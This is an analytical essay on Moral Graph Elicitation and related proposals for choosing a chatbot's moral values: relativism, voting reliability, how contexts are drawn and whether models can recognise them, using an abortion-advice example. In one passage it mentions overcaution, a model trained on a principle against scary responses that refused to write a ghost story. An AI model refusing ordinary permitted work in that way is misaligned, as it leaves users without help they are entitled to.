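In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues explain that people may adopt an ideology because of their values, as when someone favours flat organisations because they value hearing out the disempowered, or for other reasons, such as peer pressure. This account, like calling a doctrine a slogan, leaves little room for a person who holds a doctrine because she thinks it is true. To accept the step, she only has to believe that her doctrine is a poor instruction for a chatbot, which she can do without giving it up. But the method gives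 her no way to say so, because it replaces her doctrine whether or not the doctrine is true.

### Comparing values without a final standard

Klingefjord and colleagues say that their definition of "wiser" lets them approach morality "without relying on some final justification", such as Kant's categorical imperative or a rule to maximise pleasure. This could mean either that people can recognise some improvements without first agreeing on a final standard, or that no final standard exists. Kantians and utilitarians would have to reject the second claim, but MGE depends only on the first, which most people who believe in a final standard would accept. For example, a utilitarian parent can see that curiosity works better than force without calculating total happiness.

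Taylor's argument for this begins with abortion, where each side seems to start from something self-evident and neither can persuade the other. He thinks people conclude too quickly that reason is powerless in such disputes, because they assume a moral argument must prove its conclusion from premises nobody could reject. In practice, he says, we usually start from something the other person already accepts and try to show that moving from their view to ours would be a gain.

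Science has arguments of this kind too. Aristotle's followers believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they could not explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the cannon. Galileo's theory explained both the motion and why the Aristotelians had struggled with it. The Aristotelians had no similar explanation of Galileo's view. The old science also could not explain the practical power that the new science later showed. In both cases, people could judge the change an improvement by comparing the two views, without a neutral list of criteria for a good theory.

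A further kind of argument is closest to MGE. Taylor describes Joe, who resents Anne and is unsure whether he also loves her, because he has confusedly assumed that nobody can love and resent the same person. Once he sees that people can, he knows that he loves her. He doesn't need a test of love to check that his new view is better, because he reached it by clearing up a confusion. The story about discipline and curiosity has the same form, since its narrator had assumed that achievement requires force and learned that it doesn't.

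Arguments like these support only a comparison. In Taylor's words, "whatever is ultimately true, Y is better than X", and some further view may turn out to be better than Y. Even so, calling one view "wiser" than another in this sense differs from plain relativism. Taylor says that Joe made a mistake and corrected it, whereas a plain relativist would say that each of Joe's views was right by the standard he held at the time.

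But Taylor doesn't claim to have refuted relativism. He thinks that some disputes between very different cultures may be beyond argument, and that we can find out only by trying to resolve each one. Levy (2000), in *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability*, objects that everything a transition argument can show is compatible with thoroughgoing relativism. He adds that someone could reject the conclusion of even a successful argument without being irrational.

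The participant who stopped being pro-choice as her faith matured illustrates Levy's point. Another woman might have grown up believing that abortion is murder, and now think she was only repeating what her church had taught her. Each woman can explain her old view as a mistake that the other is still making. Taylor's scientific examples work because only one of the two possible changes of view can be explained as correcting a mistake, whereas here both can.

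*Full-Stack Alignment* leaves the question open. Edelman and colleagues describe theories that judge whether a value is an improvement "from the perspective of the valuer" or of the moral community. This is relativity of standards if being an improvement is just a matter of looking like one from that perspective, but an objectivist can agree if the perspective is only where people have to start looking. People can draw the arrows without choosing between these readings.

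### Chang on conflicts between two good things

MGE's other philosophical source is Ruth Chang, whose work explains how a balancing value is possible. *All Things Considered* (Chang, 2004) asks how very different considerations combine in the everyday judgment that one option is better, all things considered. For example, someone choosing a career might find deep-sea diving more exciting and selling car insurance more secure, and still conclude that one of them is better overall.

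Chang argues in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* that more comprehensive values help settle conflicts between what morality requires and what is good for us. These values are easy to overlook because most have no name. A balancing card in MGE can be seen as an attempt to write one down and give it a title. Edelman and colleagues suggest that respect for the person one is talking to is a value that covers both honesty and tact and explains when each should come first.

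Values can be compared without a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out that one thing can be better than another even if nobody can measure how much better. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, goes further and argues that things with value can always be compared. She allows that two options may be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. In that case one morality permits both options, which is different from two moralities that each require a different option.

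*Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* disputes Chang's arguments and contrasts her view with more orthodox ones, in which rational choice doesn't need a comprehensive value. MGE could still work if the orthodox views were correct, because it needs balancing values only where participants find them.

Wong's example raises a more serious difficulty. Wong's mother and her son might have used different comprehensive values to decide when family comes before happiness, and reached different answers. Chang explains how a person can settle a conflict between two values without first reducing them to one. But a shared graph also requires people who begin with different priorities to recognise the same settlement as wiser, and Chang's account doesn't guarantee that they will.

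### What a majority can establish

If participants' agreement is what makes a value wiser, then MGE is relativist, because how wise a value is depends on which Americans voted.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a standard objection to views of this kind. If a society's standards decide what is right, then a dissident who challenges its most basic standards seems to be automatically wrong. And if those standards get their authority from what reasonable and well-informed members of the society would accept, it is unclear why reasonable people elsewhere don't count. An early opponent of slavery would have lost many votes, but few people now think that winning those votes made slavery's defenders wiser.

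Klingefjord and colleagues, who designed MGE, write as if people could agree about which values are wise and still be wrong. They say that the method "is limited by the extent of human moral progress and wisdom" and may do badly in contexts where nobody has become wise yet. They also hope that a superintelligent AI could one day propose new values and arrows for people to check. These remarks make sense only if there is something for participants, or an AI, to get right.

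Agreement can instead be evidence. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than the people in it. Suppose 21 people vote yes or no on an arrow, and each has a probability *p* of judging correctly, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(21, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)²¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 11 to 21

where C(21, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 21. If *p* is 0.6, the majority is right about 83% of the time. If *p* is 0.4, perhaps because a prejudice is widespread, it is right only about 17% of the time. Everyone who votes on an arrow also reads the same GPT-4 story, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, and a story that misleads one of them will probably mislead many.

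An objectivist can therefore accept the voting step, but only where she thinks people are more likely to be right than wrong. Someone who believes that most Americans are deeply mistaken about abortion has no reason to trust their votes on which reply is wiser. She would need another reason to accept the result, such as the fairness of the procedure.

### Fixing the form of values but not their content

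Edelman and colleagues give a more general answer to the worry about imposing a morality. They propose "thick models of value", which are structured ways of recording values and norms, based on a specific view of what these are and how they fit together. MGE is one of their examples. They say that such a model can specify the structure of values "without predetermining their content", much as a grammar determines how people build sentences but not what they say. They also compare it to a type system, the part of a programming language that rejects certain malformed programs. In a footnote, they liken the approach to a metaethical framework rather than a moral theory such as utilitarianism.

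The claim is largely true of values cards. One card could have a chatbot look for ways the girl can honour her parents, and another for ways she can live independently of them. The format allows both cards without favouring either.

A harder case is a view that is essentially a rule for everyone, such as "Nobody may end a pregnancy." We can try to write it as a card called "Protecting the Child", under which the chatbot looks for chances to keep the child safe and for moments when the girl thinks of the child as her own. The format allows this card, and a model that followed it would give the girl very different advice from one that followed "Informed Autonomy". So the format doesn't shut out opponents of abortion.

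But the card lists considerations that can be outweighed, while the rule says that nothing outweighs the child's safety. MGE's definition counts balancing as a gain in wisdom, so a card that balanced the child's safety with the girl's education would look like an improvement. Someone who believes the rule would see that card as a compromise with murder. She could vote against it, but she would be arguing against the definition as well as the card.

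Edelman and colleagues have a separate category, norms, for shared rules or expectations that guide behaviour. They suggest several ways to tell a norm from other rules, including whether the relevant community accepts it, whether it helps people cooperate, and whether it came from a legitimate process. MGE doesn't collect norms, but a fuller system could. Americans as a whole do not accept a rule against all abortion. The participant's church may, but then the system would record the rule as a norm of her church, and she thinks it also binds people who have never been to church.

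They also mention the contractualist idea that good norms are those we can justify with reasons that nobody could reasonably reject. This would at least let her propose the rule for everyone and hear the objections. But the rule would then rest on what people can justify to one another rather than on what God commands, and she would probably say that God's commands don't need anyone's agreement.

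Edelman and colleagues can reply that any useful format has to exclude something, and that theirs is meant to keep out addictions, passing fads and merely instrumental goals such as acquiring wealth. That is reasonable, but an absolute prohibition doesn't belong with any of these. A values card can describe what an absolutist cares about, but it can't state her belief that some acts are always wrong. The format leaves open which of the values it admits should win, but it favors moralities built on considerations over moralities built on rules.

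### The defence as a fair public procedure

A defender of MGE could drop the claim that the graph records wisdom, and argue only that a single chatbot needs some standard and that MGE is a fair way to choose it. This defence would follow Rawls's political liberalism. Rawls thought that people who reason freely and in good faith will keep disagreeing about religion and morality, but that each could endorse the same political principles for their own reasons. He called this agreement an overlapping consensus.

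On this defence, a Catholic and an atheist could both accept "Informed Autonomy" as a standard for a public chatbot. The Catholic might accept it because she thinks faith must be freely chosen, and the atheist because she thinks people's lives are their own. Neither would have to believe that more than one morality is correct, or even that the winning value is the wisest.

Relativists could accept the defence too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wong thinks any adequate morality has to include a value of "accommodation", because serious disagreement is inevitable. Accommodation means keeping peaceful relations with people one disagrees with, trying to learn from them and being willing to compromise. This part of his theory applies to every morality, so the argument doesn't depend on the claim that several moralities are correct.

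The Rawlsian defence is contested, and abortion is a standard case against it. Michael Sandel, an American political philosopher, argued that whether it is reasonable to set a moral question aside for political purposes depends partly on which answer is correct. If the Catholic Church is right that abortion is morally equivalent to murder, it is hard to see why tolerance should take priority over preventing abortion. Rawls could reply that citizens who each insist on enforcing their own truth will never have fair terms of cooperation. But he would then be ranking fair cooperation above the participant's own value, and she hasn't agreed to that ranking.

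Rawls also addressed his argument only to people he considered reasonable, roughly those willing to offer others fair terms and keep to them. The participant might fall outside this group because she refused to let a chatbot support Islam. If so, the organisers must hear her views but need not reach a result she can accept, and they have applied a moral standard to her that they did not collect from anyone.

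Taylor's work makes a procedural defence awkward for MGE in particular. Taylor calls it "deeply mistaken" to think that a critical morality requires a procedural understanding of reason, in which people step back from their existing commitments. He thinks moral argument works by drawing those commitments out. He is writing about how people reason, not about voting rules, so his view doesn't rule out fair procedures for choosing a chatbot's standard. But MGE relies on his account to interpret its arrows. A designer who says that an arrow records only the outcome of a fair vote can't also say that it records moral learning, which was the reason for preferring a moral graph to a poll.

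The interview also fits poorly with Rawls's view. He allowed citizens to bring their religious doctrines into public debate, provided that in due course they also offered reasons that others could accept. In his account, citizens knowingly do this translation themselves, whereas in MGE the interviewer proposes it, and the participant may not realise that her original reason won't be passed on after the interview. A Rawlsian version of the method could ask her directly which of her reasons she would offer to people who don't share her faith.

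### What ordinary people believe about moral truth

The designers' philosophy answers only part of the question, because participants decide what they mean when they vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews experiments in which many people say that at most one side of a moral disagreement could be correct, but a significant number say that both could be. It notes that philosophers, by contrast, have often assumed that ordinary people are objectivists.

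As the contrast between robbery and abortion suggests, the answer often depends on the issue, even when participants decide for themselves which issues are moral. People also tend to treat an issue as objective if they have a strong view on it and think others share that view. This may explain why people are less often objectivists about abortion, since many have strong views on it but few could think there is a consensus. Some researchers conclude that many people are "meta-ethical pluralists", who are objectivists about some moral issues and relativists about others.

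People also gave more objectivist answers in competitive interactions than in cooperative ones, and a desire to punish someone made them more objectivist. Those who believe in a punishing God tended to be more objectivist too. In van Gorkum's summary of this research, people with anti-realist intuitions are a persistent minority, though some researchers think they are a majority. Their share varies with age and personality, and people lean further towards anti-realism when they see an issue as controversial.

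These findings have limits. People who deny that only one side can be correct aren't necessarily relativists, because other views also reject objectivism. Many psychology studies also rely heavily on American undergraduates, although some of this research used more diverse samples and some of its results have replicated.

The findings suggest that participants in MGE probably did not all mean the same thing by "wiser". The interview was friendly and cooperative, and the abortion request is highly controversial. Both push people away from objectivism, so some participants may have been more accommodating with the chatbot than they would be in an argument with a neighbour. The organisers could check by asking after each vote, "If someone else thinks this person did not become wiser, could you both be right?" Those who answer no would have voted for what they think is true, and those who answer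 yes may have voted only for what suits people like the girl, but MGE currently records both votes as the same arrow.

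## Who draws the contexts, and how finely

Anyone who sorts values by context has to decide how narrow the contexts should be. The girl's request could fall under a context that covers all moral advice, under "When the user is in distress", or under one so narrow that it fits only her. Sorting becomes a single default if one context covers everyone, since the same value then applies everywhere, and it becomes customization if each person has their own context and so their own value. MGE falls between these two rivals because its contexts describe kinds of situation.

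### Why narrower contexts reduce dissent

To compare points on this scale, we can define dissent as the share of people whose answer is not the most supported one in its context, averaged over the contexts and weighted by how many people each one contains:

D = Σ w(c) × [1 − m(c)]

Here w(c) is the share of all people whose answers belong to context c, and m(c) is the share of people in that context who gave its most supported answer.

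Suppose 100 people say how a chatbot should begin its reply to the girl. Sixty want it to ask her what she wants, and forty want it to send her to an older member of her church. With a single context, asking her what she wants wins, and 40% dissent.

Splitting a context further can never raise dissent. Suppose X is the most supported answer in a context, with n supporters, and a designer divides the context in two, putting n₁ of those supporters in the first part and n₂ in the second. The most supported answer in each part must have at least as many supporters as X has there. So at least n₁ + n₂ = n people still hold the winning answer in their part, and dissent is no higher than before. The same argument applies to every later split.

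How far dissent falls depends on why people disagreed. In one version of the example, the 60 people who said X pictured a girl whose church would shun her, and the 40 who said Y pictured a girl whose church would look after her. If the designer makes a context for each situation, everyone within a context agrees, and dissent drops from 40% to 0.

In another version, all 100 people considered both girls, and the same 60 said X both times while the other 40 said Y. Splitting by situation does not reduce dissent, because X wins both contexts by 60 to 40. Dissent falls only if the context also includes who is asking. If the 60 would want X when writing to the chatbot themselves, and the 40 would want Y, the designer can give each group its own context, and dissent drops to 0 here too.

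| Contexts | Dissent when people pictured different girls | Dissent when people disagreed about both girls |
|---|---|---|
| One for everybody (single default) | 40% | 40% |
| One for each situation | 0% | 40% |
| One for each situation and group of askers | 0% | 0% |
| One for each person (customization) | 0% | 0% |

Low dissent therefore does not show that a disagreement was about circumstances. Customization always brings dissent to 0, since a person alone in a context always holds its most supported answer. Even meaningless contexts reduce it. If the designer treated random pairs of the 100 people as contexts, dissent would average about 24%. To find out whether circumstances caused the disagreement, the designer has to ask the same people about each situation and see whether their answers change, as in the experiment that gives everyone the same facts about the girl.

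The measure also leaves out people who object to what others are told. We could count them by asking all 100 people about the reply that each context produces. In the second version of the example, 40 of them object to a single default of X. With a context for each group of askers, 60% of users get X, to which 40 people object, and 40% of users get Y, to which 60 people object. Splitting the context therefore removes all the measured dissent but raises average objections from 40% to 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48%. This is the worst case, because it assumes that everybody's answer was about what every user should hear. People who only wanted X for themselves would not object to others getting Y.

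### A language model writes the contexts

In MGE, a language model writes the contexts for the stories that participants vote on. Participants can reject a story, but a "no" vote doesn't show whether they disliked the new value or thought it belonged in a different context. Klingefjord and colleagues describe no step for participants to propose or redraw a context. With a single default, the company's staff usually write any exceptions, and with customization, the user or an organisation such as her church writes them.

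A model also decides which context applies during a conversation. In the demonstration about the child and the Ritalin, GPT-4 wrote a description of the current situation and matched it to the descriptions stored in the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues say that language models already identify contexts well, but they give no figures for this claim.

Their paper is also inconsistent about how narrow the trial's contexts were. In one passage they say that the context in their experiments was the prompt, which would mean one context for each of the three requests. Elsewhere they show winning values for two contexts within the abortion request. This matters because a graph with one context per request could not have separate winning values for a panicking girl and a calm one.

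Klingefjord and colleagues have a good reason to want narrow contexts. A model trained hard on one value may pursue it where it does harm, much as the model with a principle against scary responses refused to write a ghost story. If each value applies only within its context, and the context changes during a conversation, a model is less likely to push any one value too far. The researchers acknowledge that it could still do so within a context.

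But each further split leaves fewer votes per context, which makes the winning values less trustworthy even as dissent falls. Dividing every comparison in the trial among four contexts would leave at most about five votes in each, instead of 21. If each voter is right 60% of the time, as in the earlier Condorcet example, the majority's chance of being right falls from about 83% to about 68%.

### When a context mentions the user's religion

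A context such as "When advising a Christian" can convey facts about the girl's circumstances. Her church may support or shun her, she may find prayer calming, and she may want to talk to someone who shares her beliefs. An atheist adviser could take all of this into account. But the context can also select the moral standard, so that a Christian hears that abortion is wrong while an atheist in otherwise identical circumstances hears that it is permissible.

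The first job needs only situation-dependence. The second gives each religious group its own answer to the moral question, which is customization by group even if a single graph stores all the answers. A developer might defend that as agent relativism, the view that the standards of the girl's own group decide whether her act is wrong, or as respect for her right to choose her own adviser.

The wording of the context doesn't show whether her religion matters only for its practical effects or also selects the standard for the reply. Organisers could find out by asking people whether her religion should still affect the reply if everything it changes in practice, such as how her family will react and whom she trusts, were held constant. People who say yes want her religion to select the standard.

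Someone also has to decide who votes in such a context. If all participants vote, non-Christians help determine what a chatbot tells Christians about their faith. If only Christians vote, the context works like a community's own setting, except that the girl never chose it. The model applied it because she mentioned her religion while asking for advice. OpenAI's rules for customization would require an explicit instruction.

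Christians disagree about abortion, so dissent within the context may stay high. A designer could reduce it by separating Catholics from Baptists, then congregations, then individuals. Each split has the same justification, so the method provides no rule for where to stop. With enough religious contexts in the graph, even a single model would give different groups the separate moral advice that the Meaning Alignment Institute had hoped to avoid.

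### When two contexts apply at once

The girl may be both religious and in distress. Suppose the winning value for users in distress is to comfort them before anything else, and the winning value for religious users is to help them consult their faith and their conscience. If she writes in a panic, both contexts apply to her message but call for different replies. Participants who disagreed about the two values may each have been satisfied when their own value won a context, but they now disagree about which context should govern the reply.

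Klingefjord and colleagues expect this to be rare. They point out that the context changes as a conversation goes on, and conclude that the branches of the graph "are not competing with each other, but mutually support each other". The argument is convincing when one context follows another, but it does not address a single message that fits two contexts.

Sometimes one reply can follow both values, for example by comforting her in the language of her faith. If not, the organisers could add a combined context, "When a religious user is in distress", and hold a vote on it. But each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations, so ten features produce 1,024 contexts, and the whole trial collected at most 1,500 votes. Comparing PageRank scores across contexts wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the scores within each context add up to 1. A value can therefore score higher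 in one context than in another merely because fewer values are ranked there.

The organisers could instead rank the contexts, for instance by always putting distress first. This rule is sensible and most participants would probably accept it, but it puts one value ahead of another for every user, so it is a small single default inside the graph. People who think a religious girl needs her faith most when she is frightened would have to argue against the ranking, much as they would argue against a sentence in a constitution.

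Bao and colleagues propose an order of this kind for cases that raise several difficulties at once. Their example is a hospital compliance officer who wants a quick briefing for the board about a suspected leak of a contractor's spreadsheet. It is unclear who may see the information, speed conflicts with privacy, and patients, the board and the contractor have different interests. Firm limits on safety, law and privacy come first. Next, if important information is missing, the model should ask for it, hold back or refer the case to someone else. Lasting moral disagreement determines whether the model should present several positions, adapt to a legitimate context or involve people in a decision.

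Following this order, the chatbot would check that the girl is safe and then ask what kind of help she wants. Her answer might show that only one of the two contexts matters to her. But if she says she wants to know whether abortion is wrong, the disagreement will still be unresolved when the chatbot reaches the last stage.

### Adjusting moral weights to the context

Another way to handle overlapping considerations is to weight each moral view and let the context change the weights. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) formalizes this with a set of moral theories, each of which scores the available actions. Each theory has a weight, called a moral credence, that represents the share of people who support it. A context multiplies each weight by a factor between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the theory works in the circumstances, and the results are then rescaled to add up to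 1.

Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient in the room on the right or a store of scarce insulin in the room on the left. Utilitarianism, with a weight of 0.6, favours the insulin because it may save more lives. Deontology, which here means a duty to rescue anyone in immediate danger, has a weight of 0.4 and favours the patient. But the utilitarian case depends on a forecast that the blockade will last, and the robot has little time or computing power to make one. Szabo and Modgil therefore give utilitarianism a factor of only 0.1 when it judges the left room:

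utilitarianism: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, which rescales to 0.13

deontology: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which rescales to 0.87

This is a reasonable use of context, because it only requires deciding that the robot is bad at applying utilitarianism here, not that utilitarianism is false. However, the example doesn't show that the adjustment matters, since the robot saves the patient with or without it. With the scores that Szabo and Modgil assign, the patient's room gets 1.2. The insulin gets 0.6 without any adjustment and 0.2 under their more cautious rule, which uses the lower of the factor and the original weight instead of multiplying them.

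In a second example, the robot chooses the right room even though both theories score the left room higher. Both theories are now versions of utilitarianism. One scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and the other scores them 4 and 3. After the adjustment, the first theory has most of the weight for the left room and the second has most of it for the right room, so the totals are 2.2 for the left and 2.61 for the right.

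Szabo and Modgil compare overturning a unanimous ranking to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account, each department at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. They conclude that overturning a unanimous ranking is not necessarily a fault.

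The defence is not fully convincing. The reversal occurs because the weights differ between the two actions. If the same weights applied to both rooms, the left room would win, since each theory scores it higher. Rescaling also discards the relevant fact that both theories are unreliable about the left room. Each has a factor of 0.1, so the factors cancel out and leave the original weights unchanged.

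MGE would avoid this reversal because it attaches contexts to situations, not to individual replies. Another of Szabo and Modgil's results applies more widely. They prove that, under both of their rules, a suitable context can turn any starting weights into any others, as long as no theory's weight reaches 0. Suppose 60% of the weight is on asking the girl what she wants and 40% is on sending her to her church. A context with factors of 0.074 and 1 changes this to 10% and 90%. Whoever sets the factors can therefore overrule the people whose support determined the original weights, while appearing only to adjust for the circumstances. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people adjust their moral views by these rules, or that they should.

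### Can a model tell which context it is in?

All of this assumes that a model can pick out the features of a conversation that matter. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, notes that there is no general method for deciding which features of a situation are morally relevant. Researchers usually decide this separately for each task, and their tests can cover only the features they thought of in advance.

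Experimental evidence on whether models can identify what matters in a moral situation is mixed. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with people who had no training in philosophy. On 12 moral scenarios from earlier research, which present the important facts clearly, every model did at least as well as the people. On new scenarios that buried the important facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. Conversations with chatbots are usually more like the new scenarios.

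In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, irrelevant passages before moral questions, such as a description of a pleasant picnic or a bad smell. In ambiguous dilemmas, the passages changed how likely a model was to choose a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. In clear cases, unpleasant passages made one small Llama model about 30 percentage points less likely to choose the right action. The tests used three small models and GPT-4.1, so the effect may not be the same size in current models.

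Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They wrote 1,000 short moral cases and asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of each. They then asked again after adding the passages that Shaw and colleagues had used, other irrelevant details, or an unrelated earlier conversation. Software scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. Each model's average was between 0.80 and 0.86, whereas lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The added material often changed how many features a model listed, but this measure did not detect a change in what the features were about.

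The two 2026 results are compatible, because a model can list the same considerations each time and still weigh them differently. This is encouraging for MGE, because people's votes supply the ranking and the model mainly has to recognise the situation. But recognising the situation requires finer distinctions than the test measured. "When the user is in distress" and "When the user has a decision to make" could both fit the girl's message, and lists of features for the two might score well above the level for unrelated cases. The researchers point out that a model that always gave the same generic list would also pass the test.

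Recognition may not be enough either. The rewording experiment in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* also tested what happens when new facts settle a dilemma. In one scenario, a financial company's legal team told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the company's internal documents contained errors, and the customer said they would prefer to read the policy online. The model still chose to give the details itself.

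Researchers could test MGE directly by giving people and a model the same conversations and asking both to choose from the graph's list of contexts. They would then reword the conversations and measure how often the model's choice changed and how often that change led to a different winning value. The second measure would count only the errors that affect a user, since confusing two contexts with the same winning value does no harm.

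### Which contexts are legitimate

The choice of contexts can decide the result, so it needs limits. One limit is to require that people on both sides accept a context as relevant before they see which value it favours. Organisers could show participants each context without any values and ask whether it should affect the AI's reply. They would keep the contexts that most people in each opinion group accept, and only then ask which values are wiser. This would make it harder for people to approve a context because it helps their own side, although some would guess which value it favours.

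"When the user is in distress" would probably pass the test easily. The test would also remove features that affect people's judgments but shouldn't. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Nobody would agree in advance that a girl should get different advice because of a smell. The test would also remove distance, though people tend to condemn distant wrongs less severely.

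A context that mentions one group should apply in the same way to others. The participant who called abortion murder would accept "When advising a Christian", since she asked for that condition. She would reject "When advising a Muslim" if it meant helping the user follow Islam. Organisers who allowed only the first context would be favouring her religion, so they should ask about the general version, "When the user belongs to a religion". She might reject that too, but her objection would be recorded.

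Contexts should also be no finer than the model can recognise from what the user has said. For example, a girl tells the model something about her beliefs by calling herself a Christian, but not by having a name that is common among Christians. Each context should also have enough votes to make its result meaningful.

Agreeing on contexts in advance is a problem because people who disagree about abortion also disagree about which facts are relevant to it. Many people think it matters a great deal whether the girl is eight weeks pregnant or twenty-eight. Someone who believes that a fetus has a soul from conception may think it makes no difference to whether abortion is wrong. If either side can veto a context, the graph would have to leave out a fact that the other side considers decisive. If neither side can, the majority decides which facts are relevant, and the minority loses part of the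 moral argument before anyone votes on a value.

Organisers could reduce this problem by separating what is relevant to the reply from what is relevant to the morality of abortion. Both sides might agree that the length of the pregnancy affects which medical information the woman needs. They could then accept the length as a context for giving information but not for judging her choice.

### The girl's request under each approach

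The three approaches would differ less in their first reply than one might expect. They diverge when the girl asks for a moral verdict.

| Approach | First reply | If she asks whether abortion is wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single default | Questions, information and a balanced account of the options | Several views and the reasons for them, without a verdict | The company, sometimes with public input |
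| Sorting by context | Comfort if she is panicking, help with reasoning if she is calm | The winning value for that context, or the model's discretion if there is none | Participants choose the values, and a language model writes the contexts |
| User customization | A reply from the standpoint she has set, or the default if she has set none | The answer of the standpoint she has set | She does, or an organisation such as her church |

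Until she changes a setting, customization gives her only the default, and this is when sorting helps most. Whether she is panicking or thinking calmly is a real difference in her situation. People who disagree about abortion could accept that difference as relevant, and she may not be in a state to describe it herself. A default instruction to attend to circumstances could have the same effect, but a moral graph would also record which response people had judged wiser in each case.

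When she asks whether abortion is wrong, contexts that describe only her situation don't help much if people disagree about every version of it. Adding her religion to the context would produce an answer that more Christians support, but that answer would rest on a guess about which Christian view she holds and whether she wants to hear one. Asking her would be better. If she says she wants her church's teaching, the chatbot can explain it and attribute it to her church. If she doesn't know what she wants, a balanced default is safer than a verdict based on one word in her message.

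If she then asks for a clinic's address, neither her own settings nor any context both sides accept is likely to settle whether the chatbot gives it to her, so the developer has to decide.
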